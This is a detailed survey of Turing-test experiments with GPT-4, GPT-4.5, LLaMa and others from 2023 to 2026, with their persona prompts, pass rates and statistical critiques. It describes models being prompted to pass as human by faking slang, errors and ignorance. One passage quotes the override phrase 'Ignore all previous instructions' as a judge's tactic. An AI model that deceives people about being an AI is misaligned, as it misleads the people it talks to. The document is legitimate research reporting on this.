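In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023), of the University of California, San Diego, gave the judge and the witness separate roles. They ran a public website where a judge questioned one witness for up to five minutes. Each of their 45 machine witnesses combined a model, a prompt and a temperature, which controls how random the model's word choice is. Their software gave more games to the witnesses that were doing well. They analysed 4,730 games, 793 of them with human witnesses.

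The best GPT-4 witness had a pass rate of 49.7% over 855 games, compared with 66% for people. The worst passed 6% of the time, or in one game in 18. The pass rate was 21% for a GPT-4 witness with one of AI21's prompts and 20% for the best witness built on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. ELIZA, included as a control, passed 22% of the time.

The winning prompt, code-named Dragon, describes someone "young and kind of sassy" who types fast in lower case, swears now and then and doesn't take the game very seriously. The character isn't very knowledgeable, is "pretty bad at math" and never uses a full sentence when a word or two will do. Much of the prompt consists of instructions not to overdo these traits. It bans dated slang such as "innit" and limits abbreviations and errors at the start of a conversation, because it takes a while to relax with a stranger. Jones and Bergen made Dragon by slightly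 editing a prompt with a pass rate of 39%, mainly to make the character less informal.

Small changes could lower the pass rate considerably. The same prompt at a lower temperature had a pass rate of 30%, and a version that asked for fewer spelling mistakes had 35%. These two variants played only 80 and 57 games, so the sizes of the drops are uncertain. Jones and Bergen often could not tell what made a prompt work, and an edit that helped one prompt did not help another.

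ELIZA's 22% pass rate is partly a result of assistant training, which made newer models wordy and helpful. Judges had learned to recognise AI by these habits, and ELIZA lacked them. It also gave no information that could be wrong. Some judges decided that it was "too bad" to be a current AI model and must therefore be a person. A judge in 1991 would have had no reason to think this, so the same poor answers can earn a higher pass rate once judges expect machines to be good.

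Of the reasons judges gave for their verdicts, 35% concerned style and 27% concerned social or emotional qualities, such as humour or a lack of personality. Few concerned knowledge or reasoning. Judges called some witnesses machines for being too formal and others for being too informal. When they mistook a machine for a person, they often cited its slang and casual tone. They rarely gave this reason when they correctly identified a person, and more often cited a plausible life story.

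Jones and Bergen suggest that training also makes a model generic. The model learns first to produce likely text and then to avoid controversy, so its answers may be typical of people in general without sounding like any particular person. This idea is plausible but unconfirmed, because they did not test a model without assistant training. It would explain why judges complained that witnesses were boring, a problem that spelling mistakes alone could not fix.

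The public test ran on a free website, and nobody paid the players to try hard. Some human witnesses pretended to be machines, which lowered the standard that GPT-4 had to meet. When few people were online, a judge could meet one machine after another and start to assume that every witness was one. Jones and Bergen removed 2,104 games in which the judge's last three witnesses had all been machines, but they thought some of this bias remained.

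### The controlled test

Jones and Bergen fixed several of these problems in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024). They recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and each played once. They assigned the roles at random and published their hypotheses in advance. About 100 judges questioned each kind of witness for up to five minutes. Both language models used the Dragon prompt, with small changes that updated the news and made the character a Prolific worker.

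| Witness | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| People | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 54% |
| GPT-3.5 | 50% |
| ELIZA | 22% |

Software delayed the models' messages to imitate the time a person takes to read, think and type. By its formula, a 30-character answer to a 50-character question would take about 12 seconds. Judges interpreted slow replies in different ways. One was 100% confident that GPT-4 was human because it had apparently taken a while to google Addis Ababa, while another was 100% confident that a real person was a machine, partly because the replies took so long.

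The judges gave reasons similar to those in the public test. Style accounted for 43% of them and knowledge or reasoning for only 10%. Judges who called a language model a machine most often said that it was forcing a persona, was too informal or lacked personality, so the sassy young character had drawbacks as well as benefits. Judges were correct in 78% of the games where they asked about logic or maths. This is better than the pass rates would suggest, but it includes games with ELIZA, and only a minority of judges asked such questions. Over a third made small talk, which suited a character who claimed not to know much.

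GPT-3.5's results are a good reason not to treat a pass rate as a property of the model. With the Dragon prompt, it had passed in only 14% of 28 games on the public website, but now it passed in half of 101. The model was a newer version and the prompt was slightly different, but the judges had changed too. Many players on the website had practice, and accuracy there had risen with the number of games played, while the Prolific judges were all new to the test.

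Jones and Bergen conclude that GPT-4 passed. Judges called it human at a rate not significantly different from 50%, with an interval of roughly 44% to 63%. The rate for ELIZA was clearly lower, which showed that the judges were not just guessing. But they called people human significantly more often than they did GPT-4, so the paper's title, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human*, is too strong. As a group, the judges could distinguish the two, though not well. If half of the witnesses had been GPT-4 and half people, the same judges would have been right about 57% of the time.

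The conference version of *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) added a second experiment, with undergraduates. GPT-4o, a later model given the same prompt, had a pass rate of 77%, against 71% for people. GPT-4o played only 63 games, according to Temtsin and colleagues, so the six-point lead means little. But this was the first of these two-party tests in which a model did at least as well as the human witnesses.

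Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, explains why a score of 50% means different things in two-party and three-party tests. A perfect imitation scores 50% only in a three-party test. In a two-party test it gets the same pass rate as people, which was 67% in the controlled test, so GPT-4's 54% was 13 points too low. Rahimov and colleagues confuse the two formats when they object that a machine should never score above 50% in a two-party test and that a higher figure shows something was wrong with the experiment.

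### The early three-party tests

Judges who could compare the machine with a person did much better. In 2025 Restrepo Echavarría reported ten tests of ChatGPT-4, OpenAI's chat service running GPT-4, in which the judge talked over WhatsApp with the model and a person for about seven minutes. Nine of the ten judges correctly identified which was which. They said they recognised the machine because its answers were more intelligent than the person's, so any persona it had did not hide its ability well enough.

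Giunti points out that ten games are very few. Restrepo Echavarría calculated that guessing would produce this result less than 1% of the time, but that is the chance of exactly nine correct answers. The chance of nine or more is 11 in 1,024, or just over 1%. The judges were almost certainly not guessing, but the data are compatible with a true success rate for them of anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%. All ten games also used the same prompt, so they are weak evidence of what GPT-4 could have done with another.

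Temtsin and colleagues ran a larger and more careful experiment at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, and their first results appeared in January 2025. Each judge sat in a separate room with two laptops, one connected to a person and the other to GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4. Judges had no time limit and finished by labeling one laptop "HUMAN" and the other "COMPUTER". They were right in 36 of 37 games, which gave the machine a win rate of 3%.

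They also ran 37 games in which a man pretended to be a woman, as Turing had described. Judges identified the man and the woman correctly in only 16 (43%). (One sentence in the paper swaps the two results, but the abstract and statistical tables make clear which is which.) By Turing's comparison, GPT-4 Turbo therefore had to fool the judge in 21 of its 37 games, but it succeeded in only one.

The researchers tried to avoid a witness that sounded like an assistant. They asked candidate models "Are you a bot?" and rejected any that said yes. In the prompt, they told GPT-4 Turbo that it was a student at the university and added "Do not act like an assistant." But they also asked for formal language with frequent grammatical errors, in answers of up to two sentences. That is an odd mixture for a student chatting with a stranger, and formality was one of the things that had made judges suspicious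 in San Diego. The researchers also told the model to pause before answering, but a language model can't delay its own messages, which is why Jones and Bergen had used separate software.

### Why the formats disagree

| Test | Format | Machine's character | Length of game | Judges right about the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Human or Not?", 2023 | two-party | many personas on several models | 2 minutes | 60% |
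| San Diego, public, 2023 | two-party | GPT-4 as a sassy young person | up to 5 minutes | 50% |
| San Diego, controlled, 2024 | two-party | GPT-4, almost the same persona | up to 5 minutes | 46% |
| Restrepo Echavarría, 2025 | three-party | ChatGPT-4 with one prompt | about 7 minutes | 90% |
| Canterbury, 2025 | three-party | GPT-4 Turbo as a student writing formally | no limit, 14 minutes on average | 97% |

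Part of the difference arises because a machine can seem human enough when judged alone and still seem less human than a person. A standard model of such judgements can be used to estimate the size of this effect. Under this model, judges' impressions of how human a witness seems follow a bell curve, with the same spread for GPT-4 as for people, and judges say "human" when an impression is above a fixed level. In the controlled test, judges said "human" for 67% of people and 54% of GPT-4's performances, which puts the average person 0.44 standard deviations above the level and GPT-4 0.10 above, a difference of 0.34. A judge who met one of each and picked whichever seemed more human would be right with probability Φ(0.34/√2), or about 60%, where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *x*.

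The change of scoring would thus raise accuracy from roughly 57% to 60%, far below 97%. If accuracy were 60%, chance could just about explain Restrepo Echavarría's nine out of ten, but not 36 out of 37. The calculation assumes that judges treat each witness as they would have treated it alone, and they probably don't. A judge with two witnesses can ask both the same question and compare their answers. The Canterbury judges also belonged to the same university as the human witness, so the person could answer any questions about campus life from experience, while GPT-4 Turbo would have to invent something.

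Knowing the proportion of machines also helps judges. In a three-party test, they know that exactly one witness is a machine, so they can't misjudge the proportion. In the controlled two-party test, three in four judges faced a machine, but the instructions said only that the partner would be either a human or an AI. Judges who assumed an even chance would have been too ready to take a machine for a human. On the public website, players who thought nobody else was online would have been too ready to take a human for a machine.

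The effect of longer conversations is harder to establish. Rahimov and colleagues credit the extra time for Canterbury's 97%, and more questions should give a judge more evidence. But 14 minutes split between two witnesses is only about seven minutes each, and judges were right in all four games that ended within five minutes. Temtsin and colleagues found no significant relation between a game's length and the judge's accuracy. Longer conversations could still help. Judges chose when to stop, so those who spotted the machine at once would finish early and unsure ones would continue, which could hide any benefit of talking longer. Judges also made only one mistake about the machine, so there was very little variation in accuracy to analyze.

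The models and prompts also differed, which may matter as much as the format. Jones and Bergen had found Dragon by trying many prompts over thousands of games, during which GPT-4's pass rate varied from 6% to 50%. Temtsin and colleagues used one prompt, which they had checked in conversations of ten questions and answers. It might have done badly in a two-party game as well. None of these experimenters tried the same model with the same prompt in both formats, so nobody can say how much of the gap between 46% and 97% is due to having a second witness.

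Temtsin and colleagues' result is good evidence that judges could pick out GPT-4 Turbo when it played a formal student. They suggest that the result may hold for other language models, but it was a weak guide to newer models with better personas, which won three-party tests in 2025.

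## Three-party tests in which persona-prompted models beat people, 2025 and 2026

In March 2025, two months after the first Canterbury results, Jones and Bergen reported a three-party experiment with the opposite outcome. Judges questioned a real person alongside GPT-4.5, a newer OpenAI model prompted to play a quiet student who used slang, and picked the model as the human in 73% of games. Their full account, which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2026 as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, also covers a later test that gave judges three times as long.

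The study showed that a good persona can fool judges even when there is a second witness. But GPT-4.5 lost most of its games without a persona, so people disagree about whether the model passed the test or the researchers who instructed it did.

### Eight rounds on a split screen

Jones and Bergen first ran the experiment with 126 psychology students at their university, who were 21 on average and received course credit. After analysing those games, they repeated it with 158 people from Prolific, whose average age was 39. They registered their hypotheses before each run, so they could not choose them to fit the results. One hypothesis was that judges would do no better than chance against GPT-4.5 and Meta's large model LLaMa-3.1-405B when both played the persona.

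Each participant played eight rounds, four as judge and four as human witness, in random order. The judge saw two conversations side by side and knew that one was with a person and the other with a machine. The judge wrote first, and messages could be up to 300 characters long. After five minutes, or sooner if they wished, judges chose which witness they thought was human, said how confident they were and explained their choice, but they weren't told whether they were right.

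The median game lasted 4.2 minutes, and a typical conversation had eight messages, about four of them from the judge. The San Diego judges had to keep two conversations going, so they didn't send each witness many more messages than people sent in the two-minute chats of "Human or Not?".

In their four rounds as judge, participants met one machine of each of these kinds:

- GPT-4.5 with the persona
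- LLaMa with the persona
- GPT-4.5 or LLaMa with a plain prompt
- ELIZA or GPT-4o, as a weaker opponent for comparison

Each judge met GPT-4.5 with the persona only once, so a few gullible judges could not give it many wins. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games after exclusions.

### The plain prompt and the persona prompt

The plain prompt told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and added, "Your goal is to convince the interrogator that you are a human." It also contained the instructions given to human participants, a description of the screen and news from after the model's training. The version for the student games listed current psychology courses, and the one for Prolific mentioned the pay. So even without a persona, the prompt gave the model much of what a real participant would know, but no guidance on how to sound like one.

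The persona prompt added the character of a young, rather introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen give the character's age as 19. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), which reuses 557 pairs of conversations from the study to test language models as judges, describes the character as a "chill" and "nerdy" college student.

This character was quieter than Dragon, the sassy persona of the earlier two-party tests, but probably helped in a similar way. An introvert can give short answers without seeming evasive, and slang hides the polished style that judges associate with AI assistants. Judges also don't expect a 19-year-old to know much. Jones and Bergen didn't vary these traits one at a time, so it isn't clear which mattered.

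Jones and Bergen chose the persona after an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models, in which this prompt, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa did best. Choosing the top performers this way can overstate how good they are, because luck may have helped them. Jones and Bergen avoided this problem by measuring the win rates in new games. The search still gave the machines an advantage, because the researchers had selected the machine witnesses, but not the human ones, for their performance.

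Software delayed every machine's messages, as in the 2024 test. The delay can be written in outline as

delay = *a* × (characters in the judge's message) + *b* × (characters in the reply) + a pause for thinking,

where *a* stands for the time a person needs to read a character and *b* for the longer time needed to type one. The delay makes long answers costly in a five-minute game, because the judge spends more of the time waiting. A talkative witness would get through fewer exchanges, while an introverted one could answer at a pace that seemed natural for a chat.

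### The win rates

| Witness | Students | Prolific | Overall | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | 254 |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 247 |
| LLaMa with plain prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% | 123 |
| GPT-4.5 with plain prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% | 141 |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 133 |
| GPT-4o with plain prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% | 125 |

GPT-4.5 with the persona beat the human witnesses in both groups. The students' preference is more surprising because they attended the same university as the human witnesses, which had seemed a possible reason for the Canterbury judges' success. The San Diego students still picked GPT-4.5 in more than two thirds of their games, so a shared campus isn't enough to expose a machine. The list of courses in the prompt may have helped the model answer some of their questions.

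LLaMa won 56% of its games overall, with 49 wins in 108 games with students and 90 in 139 with Prolific judges. Chance would rarely produce so large a gap between the groups. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, a news release from May 2026, calls LLaMa "statistically indistinguishable from the humans it was compared against". That describes the students' verdicts reasonably well, but the Prolific judges chose LLaMa over real people significantly more often than chance would predict.

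GPT-4o scored 21%, but Jones and Bergen used it as a baseline and gave it only the plain prompt. With a persona, the same model had been judged human in 77% of its two-party games. Its low score is therefore little evidence of how it would have done as the introverted student, and the study doesn't show that GPT-4.5 was better than GPT-4o at playing a character.

GPT-4.5 scored 73% with the persona and 36% without it, which is the useful comparison for judging the prompt's effect. Wellyanto and colleagues also describe the result as strongly prompt-dependent, but they compare the 73% with the 49.7% pass rate of Jones and Bergen's best GPT-4 witness in 2023. That comparison doesn't isolate the prompt's effect, because the models and test formats differed and both witnesses had a persona.

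The Canterbury team has a better claim than the San Diego team to have first tested language models rigorously by Turing's method, although the San Diego news release claims this for its own study. The Canterbury team had also played the game between a man and a woman. The new result in San Diego was that a model won. Jones and Bergen call their design "standard" because most commentators take Turing to have meant one judge, one person, one machine and five minutes, and they use 50% as the pass mark. Turing's own comparison would set the mark at the score of a man pretending to be a woman, which was 57% at Canterbury. GPT-4.5's 73% is well above that and LLaMa's 56% is about the same, though the two studies used different judges and asked them different questions.

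### Testing against 50%

GPT-4.5 with the persona won 74 of its 107 games with students. Random guessing by the judges would have given it 53 or 54 wins on average, with a standard deviation of about 5, so its total was roughly four standard deviations above chance. ELIZA won 11 of its 60 games with students, nearly five standard deviations below the 30 expected from guessing.

LLaMa's 49 wins in 108 games with students are harder to interpret. If the judges had guessed, it would have won about 54, and chance could easily explain the difference. Jones and Bergen count this as a pass because the judges did not identify the person significantly more often than chance. But the students may have had some ability to tell LLaMa from a person that 108 games were too few to reveal. The 95% interval for LLaMa's win rate runs from about 36% to 55%, so the students' true accuracy could have been as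 high as 64%.

A win rate near 50% could also come from judges clicking at random without reading the conversations, which would make any program look human. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check for this. The same kinds of judges, with the same screen and time limit, picked the person over ELIZA in 77% of games, so many of them must have been paying attention.

ELIZA's score also sets a limit on how many judges could have been guessing. Suppose a share *g* of judges guess, and the rest pick the machine at a rate *w*. The win rate is then

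*g*/2 + (1 − *g*)*w*.

If attentive judges never picked ELIZA and guessers picked it half the time, about 46% of judges must have been guessing to give ELIZA its 23% win rate. Some judges did pick ELIZA for a reason, so the real share was probably smaller. Guessing would have pulled GPT-4.5's win rate towards 50%. Attentive judges therefore chose it 73% of the time if nobody guessed, and more than 90% of the time if 46% of judges did.

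A rate clearly above 50% is stronger evidence than a rate close to it, because carelessness and small samples can both hide a difference between machine and person, but carelessness can't create a consistent preference for the machine. Jones and Bergen say they know of nobody who had required a program to outscore people to pass. Judges who reliably favour one witness must be responding to some difference between the two, which makes it harder to call them "indistinguishable".

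*Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of particular people, summarises that GPT-4.5 failed without a persona. This is right overall, since GPT-4.5 with a plain prompt won 50 of 141 games across the student and Prolific groups, clearly fewer than the half expected if judges had guessed. The students' verdicts support the summary, but on Prolific GPT-4.5 won 32 of 76 games, which is not significantly below half.

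Jones and Bergen also report that GPT-4.5 with the plain prompt did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Each comparison had fewer than 80 games per witness, which may be too few to detect a difference. With the two groups combined, GPT-4.5 leads ELIZA by 12 percentage points, and that lead is probably real.

### Fifteen minutes

Critics of the 2014 claim had objected that five minutes was too short, and Jones and Bergen tested that objection. They recruited another 205 people from Prolific and made every game last the full 15 minutes. Each participant played four rounds, two of them as judge. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used its successor, GPT-5, with the same persona prompt. The typical conversation now had 22 messages.

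| Witness | Wins | Games | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with persona | 89 | 150 | 59.3% |
| LLaMa with persona | 84 | 151 | 55.6% |
| ELIZA | 16 | 95 | 16.8% |

The judges still could not pick out the person when the machine was a language model with the persona. For LLaMa, the 95% interval for the win rate was about 48% to 64%, so its judges' true accuracy was probably no higher than 52%. This is better evidence of a pass than LLaMa's result with the students, which did not rule out that the judges had real skill. GPT-5's lead over people was only just significant after correction for the number of tests, so the evidence that it beat people is much weaker than for GPT-4.5.

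Extra time may have helped the judges a little. Among Prolific judges, LLaMa's win rate with the same persona fell from 65% in the short games to 56% in the long ones, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. Either drop alone could be luck, but two drops of about ten points are less likely to be. However, different people played the long games, at a later date, and they may have judged better because they knew more about AI. Within the long games, judges who exchanged more messages were no more accurate.

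In the five-minute games, longer conversations were associated with more accurate verdicts about LLaMa but less accurate ones about ELIZA. The ELIZA result probably arose because judges could stop early, as at Canterbury, so those who recognized ELIZA at once had the shortest games. Requiring everyone to stay for 15 minutes removed this problem.

GPT-5's 59% is also well below the 76% that GPT-4.5 scored on Prolific. Longer games may make even a strong model easier to detect, or GPT-5 may have played this character less well. Jones and Bergen changed the model and the time limit together, so their data can't separate the two explanations.

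### What the judges asked

Jones and Bergen sorted the judges' questions into types, and one game could include several.

| What judges did | Share of games |
|---|---|
| Small talk about the witness's day, job or other personal details | 61% |
| Questions about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences | 50% |
| Asking outright whether the witness was human | 19% |
| Checking whether the witness knew about its situation, such as the weather or the game's screen | 13% |
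| Questions of knowledge or reasoning, including current events | 12% |

Small talk favored the models because a judge can't check what a stranger did that morning, and an answer of four or five words is normal. Only about one game in eight included questions like the ones Turing had imagined, about sonnets, arithmetic and chess.

Judges were most often right when they typed something strange, such as random letters or nonsense words, or when they tried a jailbreak, a message such as "Ignore all previous instructions" that is meant to make a model drop its instructions. Jones and Bergen do not credit the tactics themselves for this accuracy, because judges rarely used them and those who did may have been better judges anyway.

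Asking about the weather or human experiences was the least effective way for judges to identify the machine. Models learn from text, and people have written an enormous amount about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces, so a model can draw on many descriptions of things it has never experienced.

A less personal question worked in one game on the public version of the experiment. The judge opened both conversations with "Hi, how many words are there in this sentence?" One witness answered 8 and, when asked if it was sure, claimed to have counted again and repeated the answer. The other correctly answered 9 and, when asked the same thing, replied "yes?" The judge thought this witness sounded puzzled at being doubted over something obvious, and correctly picked it as the human.

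People miscount, and Turing had expected machines to make mistakes on purpose, so the wrong number alone was not conclusive. But a person who actually recounted nine words would almost certainly notice the error, which made the follow-up more informative than the original question. The judge could also interpret the person's mild irritation only by comparing it with the other reply. This was one game against an unidentified machine, and a different model might have counted correctly, but it is a good example of how judges can compare two witnesses by asking both the same thing.

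Judges most often explained their verdicts by citing style (27%), such as typing errors, or the flow of the conversation (23%). Many could give no reason beyond a feeling. Judges were most accurate when they noticed how a witness handled questions, for example that it "always asks question back". Eugene Goostman had relied on this habit, but some San Diego judges evidently found it suspicious.

Lack of knowledge was another good clue that a witness was human. One judge wrote that the witness "didn't know something that any AI should know". To pass, a language model therefore has to appear not to know things that a person wouldn't know. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models were winning because they made mistakes the way a human would.

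As in the two-party tests, judges' expectations of AI sometimes helped ELIZA. Several people who chose it as the human said it had been sarcastic, or too rude to be an AI, when it was only following its therapist script by replying with questions.

Prolific judges more often asked about emotions or tried to get the witness to say something taboo, while students asked more logic and maths questions. The students were more accurate than Prolific judges with all but one of the approaches, so their choice of questions doesn't explain their better results. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students benefited from knowledge they shared with the human witness, such as current slang or places to eat on campus.

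In the exit survey, neither age, knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently predicted accuracy. A few factors predicted it in only one group. For instance, students who thought they had done well had done better, but this was not true on Prolific. With so many survey questions, one or two such links will usually turn up by chance. The 15-minute study also found no effect of knowledge or chatbot use. However, participants rated their own knowledge, and few are likely to have built or studied language models for a living, so the finding is only that well-informed members of the public did no better than other members of the public.

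### Who passed, the model or the author of the prompt?

The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 fooled 73 percent of people into thinking it was human* objects that the model passed only after researchers had deliberately made it worse, by telling it to make typing errors, skip punctuation and be bad at maths. On this view, the researchers worked out how to fool the judges, and the model followed their instructions. The lines the article prints as the prompt include Dragon's rule against using a full sentence when a word or two will do, so they seem to come from the earlier tests.

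Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system, including ELIZA, needs some kind of programming or instructions. A language model with no prompt would fail trivially, by admitting to being an AI, and nobody would learn anything about its abilities.

A comparison with the contest programs helps show how much of the credit belongs to the persona prompt and how much to the model. The prompt supplied a character and some background facts, but no ready-made answers like those Whalen had written for his cleaner character. GPT-4.5 had to make up its own replies to unforeseen questions, keep them consistent and decide how its character would react to a joke. Those tasks were most of what Whalen and his rivals had found impossible to program.

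The win rates also support crediting both the prompt and the model. With the plain prompt, GPT-4.5 won 36% of the time and LLaMa 38%. The persona raised GPT-4.5's win rate by 37 points and LLaMa's by 18, though this character may have happened to suit GPT-4.5. Both models needed the persona to do well, and how well they did depended on their skill in using it.

Jones and Bergen also argue that training could produce the same behaviour without a prompt. They cite *HAL* (2026), in which Hasan, Zhao and Hoque compared sets of dialogues to find traits that make conversation seem human, combined the traits into a score and trained models to raise it. In large-scale evaluations, people more often perceived a model trained this way as humanlike. This is good evidence that a model can learn humanlike conversation through training and doesn't need instructions for it. It is less clear that this answers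 the objection. The trained model would deserve credit for its manner as a person does for habits learned at school, but researchers would still have chosen the habits. Hasan and colleagues also measured how humanlike the model seemed, and seeming humanlike is easier than beating a person in front of a judge who is looking for the machine.

Another version of the objection is that the persona was just a superficial trick that relied on slang and lower-case letters. Jones and Bergen concede that the judges' attention to style partly supports this. But they argue that a machine in a three-party test must seem more human than at least half of the people it is compared with, so such tricks could make a model fail but could not by themselves make it succeed.

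That argument is weaker than it looks. If judges decide mainly on style, and most human witnesses write in an ordinary way, a machine with a more striking style could beat them. Jones and Bergen didn't test this directly by giving the same slang to a program with little ability, such as ELIZA, and measuring how far its score rose. The difference between GPT-4.5 and LLaMa is better evidence for their conclusion, because both models had the same instructions about slang.

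Some of the persona's success also depends on having human judges. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), the judge was BERT, a language model trained to distinguish human text from machine text. For most models, adding an abstract description of a persona made the text no harder to detect, and sometimes slightly easier. Examples of a person's writing helped more. The tasks were different, so this doesn't contradict the San Diego result, but it suggests that a persona can match people's ideas of how a young person writes while leaving statistical traces that people don't notice.

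Bergen draws a narrower conclusion from the models' failures with the plain prompt. He told UC San Diego that they have the ability to appear humanlike, "but maybe not as much the ability to figure out what it would take". GPT-4.5 could produce the behaviour with the persona prompt, but it did not arrive at that behaviour on its own with the plain prompt, which gave it the aim and the facts.

Another possible explanation is that training makes a model behave like a polite assistant unless told otherwise, even if it could describe a more convincing approach. One could test this by having a model write its own persona prompt and then play the character. A win would show that the model could already devise a convincing persona and needed only a prompt to use it. Jones and Bergen's comparison of models with and without a persona can't distinguish a model that lacks this ability from one that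 doesn't apply it unprompted. The comparison also covers only models from 2024 and early 2025. Jones and Bergen tested GPT-5 only with the persona, so the study doesn't show whether newer models still need one.

It is also unclear how much the exact wording of the prompts mattered. Jones told UC San Diego that it was "relatively easy" to prompt these models to be indistinguishable from humans. Pass rates varied widely in his 2023 public test, which suggests that it was not easy then. The 2026 paper is more cautious than the interview and recommends more rigorous research on what makes a prompt succeed.

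The human witnesses received no coaching. Jones and Bergen raise the possibility that people would have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to act like an introverted 19-year-old and use slang. An easy experiment would show how much of GPT-4.5's 73% win rate was due to the role. If coached people won 50% of the time against GPT-4.5, the role would explain all of the model's lead. If they still lost, something else in the model's replies would have to explain why judges found it more human.

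The character was also invented. *Identity from the Outside* points out that the judges were strangers who had a few minutes of text and could check the student only against their general idea of a young person. Imitating a particular 19-year-old to that person's friends would be a different task, because the friends would know which jokes the person makes and which stories are false.

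## Tests that changed the judges, their incentives or the language

The persona's success in San Diego may have depended on the judges. They earned nothing extra for a correct verdict, made small talk in most games and asked their questions in English, the language with the most text for models to learn from. Researchers in Israel and Finland have since changed some of these conditions, and others have used software as the judge.

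### A bonus, a quiz and a helpful witness

Rahimov and colleagues, at Ariel University in Israel, wanted to know whether a model that passes an easy version of the test would also pass a harder one. They recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks, and used Llama 3.2 1B, a language model from Meta with a billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The Llama model that played the student in San Diego had about 400 times as many.

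In the simple version, participants chatted with one partner for two minutes, said whether it was a human or an AI, and received $0.50 whatever they answered. The enhanced version differed in several ways:

- The judge questioned a person and the model in two windows and had to say which was which.
- The conversation lasted five minutes.
- The judge and the human witness each earned another $0.50 if the judge was right.
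- Participants read instructions for their own role only, and a short quiz screened out those who had not paid attention.

The bonus gave the human witness a reason to help the judge, as the woman does in Turing's 1950 game. The hidden people at the Royal Society in 2014 had no such incentive.

The researchers ran each version with and without a persona prompt, which asked for typing errors, hesitation, sarcasm, slang and personal anecdotes.

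| Prompt | Simple version, judges right | Enhanced version, judges right |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 28 of 41 (68%) | 27 of 29 (93%) |
| Persona | 18 of 41 (44%) | 22 of 31 (71%) |

Judges did about 25 points better in the enhanced version of the test, whether or not the model used the persona. Rahimov and colleagues conclude that a model can pass a weak test and fail a robust one. They believe they were the first to test the same model in two settings, which the earlier experiments with GPT-4 had not done.

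The two columns measure different things. In the simple version, participants thought they might be talking to a person, but their partner was always the model. The 44% is therefore the share of participants who said "AI", and anyone who always gave that answer would have scored 100%. The model passed 56% of the time with the persona and 32% without it, but there is no human pass rate to compare these with. In the enhanced version, guessing would have scored 50%.

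Other two-party tests provide a rough estimate of the missing figure. Judges called people human 67% of the time in San Diego's controlled test and 73% of the time in AI21's online game. If the Mechanical Turk judges would have done the same, the bell-curve model of judgement that gives 60% for GPT-4 predicts that judges who met both witnesses would pick the person 58% to 63% of the time when the program used the persona and 74% to 78% of the time when it did not.

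The actual scores, 71% with the persona and 93% without it, are higher, but the samples are small. The result with the persona, 22 out of 31, is compatible with a true accuracy of about 53% to 84%, so the change in scoring could explain all of that improvement. Without the persona, the interval is about 78% to 98%, so something else in the enhanced version probably helped as well, possibly the extra three minutes, the money, the quiz or the witness's cooperation. The researchers changed all of these together, so it is impossible to tell from their data which one mattered.

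The judges' choice of topic did not help much. Eleven of the 31 conversations with the persona were mainly about the weather, and judges were right in eight of them. Rahimov and colleagues point out that judges did better with less common subjects, such as humour, logic or human experience, but their 83% figure comes from five correct verdicts out of six.

### Their objections to the San Diego test

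Rahimov and colleagues also criticised the experimental design in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), where Jones and Bergen first reported that GPT-4.5 won 73% of its three-party games. Jones and Bergen's later 15-minute games address some of these criticisms.

| Objection to the five-minute games | What happened in the 15-minute games |
|---|---|
| A typical conversation had about 8 messages, compared with 14 in the enhanced test | About 22 messages |
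| People played eight rounds, so one game could bias the next, and accuracy fell over time | Four rounds, two of them as judge |
| The same people played judge and witness, which may have confused them | People still played both roles |
| Judges preferred the person to ELIZA only about three times in four | About five times in six |
| Judges took no quiz and earned no bonus for being right | No comparison of judges with and without these |

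The objection about length has the clearest answer, because judges had far more messages to read than in Rahimov and colleagues' own test, which also lasted only five minutes, and they still could not pick out the person. Having fewer rounds also gives one game less chance to affect the next.

The 15-minute games do not show what effect a bonus would have had. It might have discouraged judges from asking about the weather, and a quiz might have removed some of the judges who preferred ELIZA. But judges can do well without either. Rahimov and colleagues note that Temtsin and colleagues used no quiz or bonus at Canterbury, where judges were right in 36 of 37 games.

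The enhanced test is also weak evidence against the San Diego results because it used a different model. Judges who correctly identify a very small model 71% of the time might not identify GPT-4.5, and Rahimov and colleagues warn that results might vary with more advanced systems.

### A test in Finnish

In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), Segersven and Henttonen expected a language model to do worse in Finnish than in English. Models have much less Finnish text to learn from, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the written standard. Finns are also heavy users of AI, so they might recognise its style. In an earlier experiment with human imitators, even second-generation Finnish Somalis found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

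In May 2026, 36 people completed the test online. Each was a judge and a witness at the same time, with different partners. The judge typed a question, and the screen showed a person's answer and one from OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 together, so the judge could not use reply speed to tell them apart. After each pair of answers, the judge chose which one they thought was human, rated their confidence from 1 to 4 and gave a reason.

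The Finnish judges had no time limit, and their games took between 30 and 100 minutes. But they asked only about five questions on average, roughly as many as each witness got in the five-minute games in San Diego, so they had much more time to think about each question.

Segersven and Henttonen used ChatGPT to write the persona. They told it that they were organising a Turing test about language and culture and asked for a prompt that would make a language model a credible imitator. The prompt describes a Finnish student or working adult aged 18 to 35 who is used to typing quickly on a phone. Its instructions are to use incomplete sentences, hesitation, forgotten details and light sarcasm, and to avoid lists, constant friendly validation and "understanding everything too quickly and perfectly".

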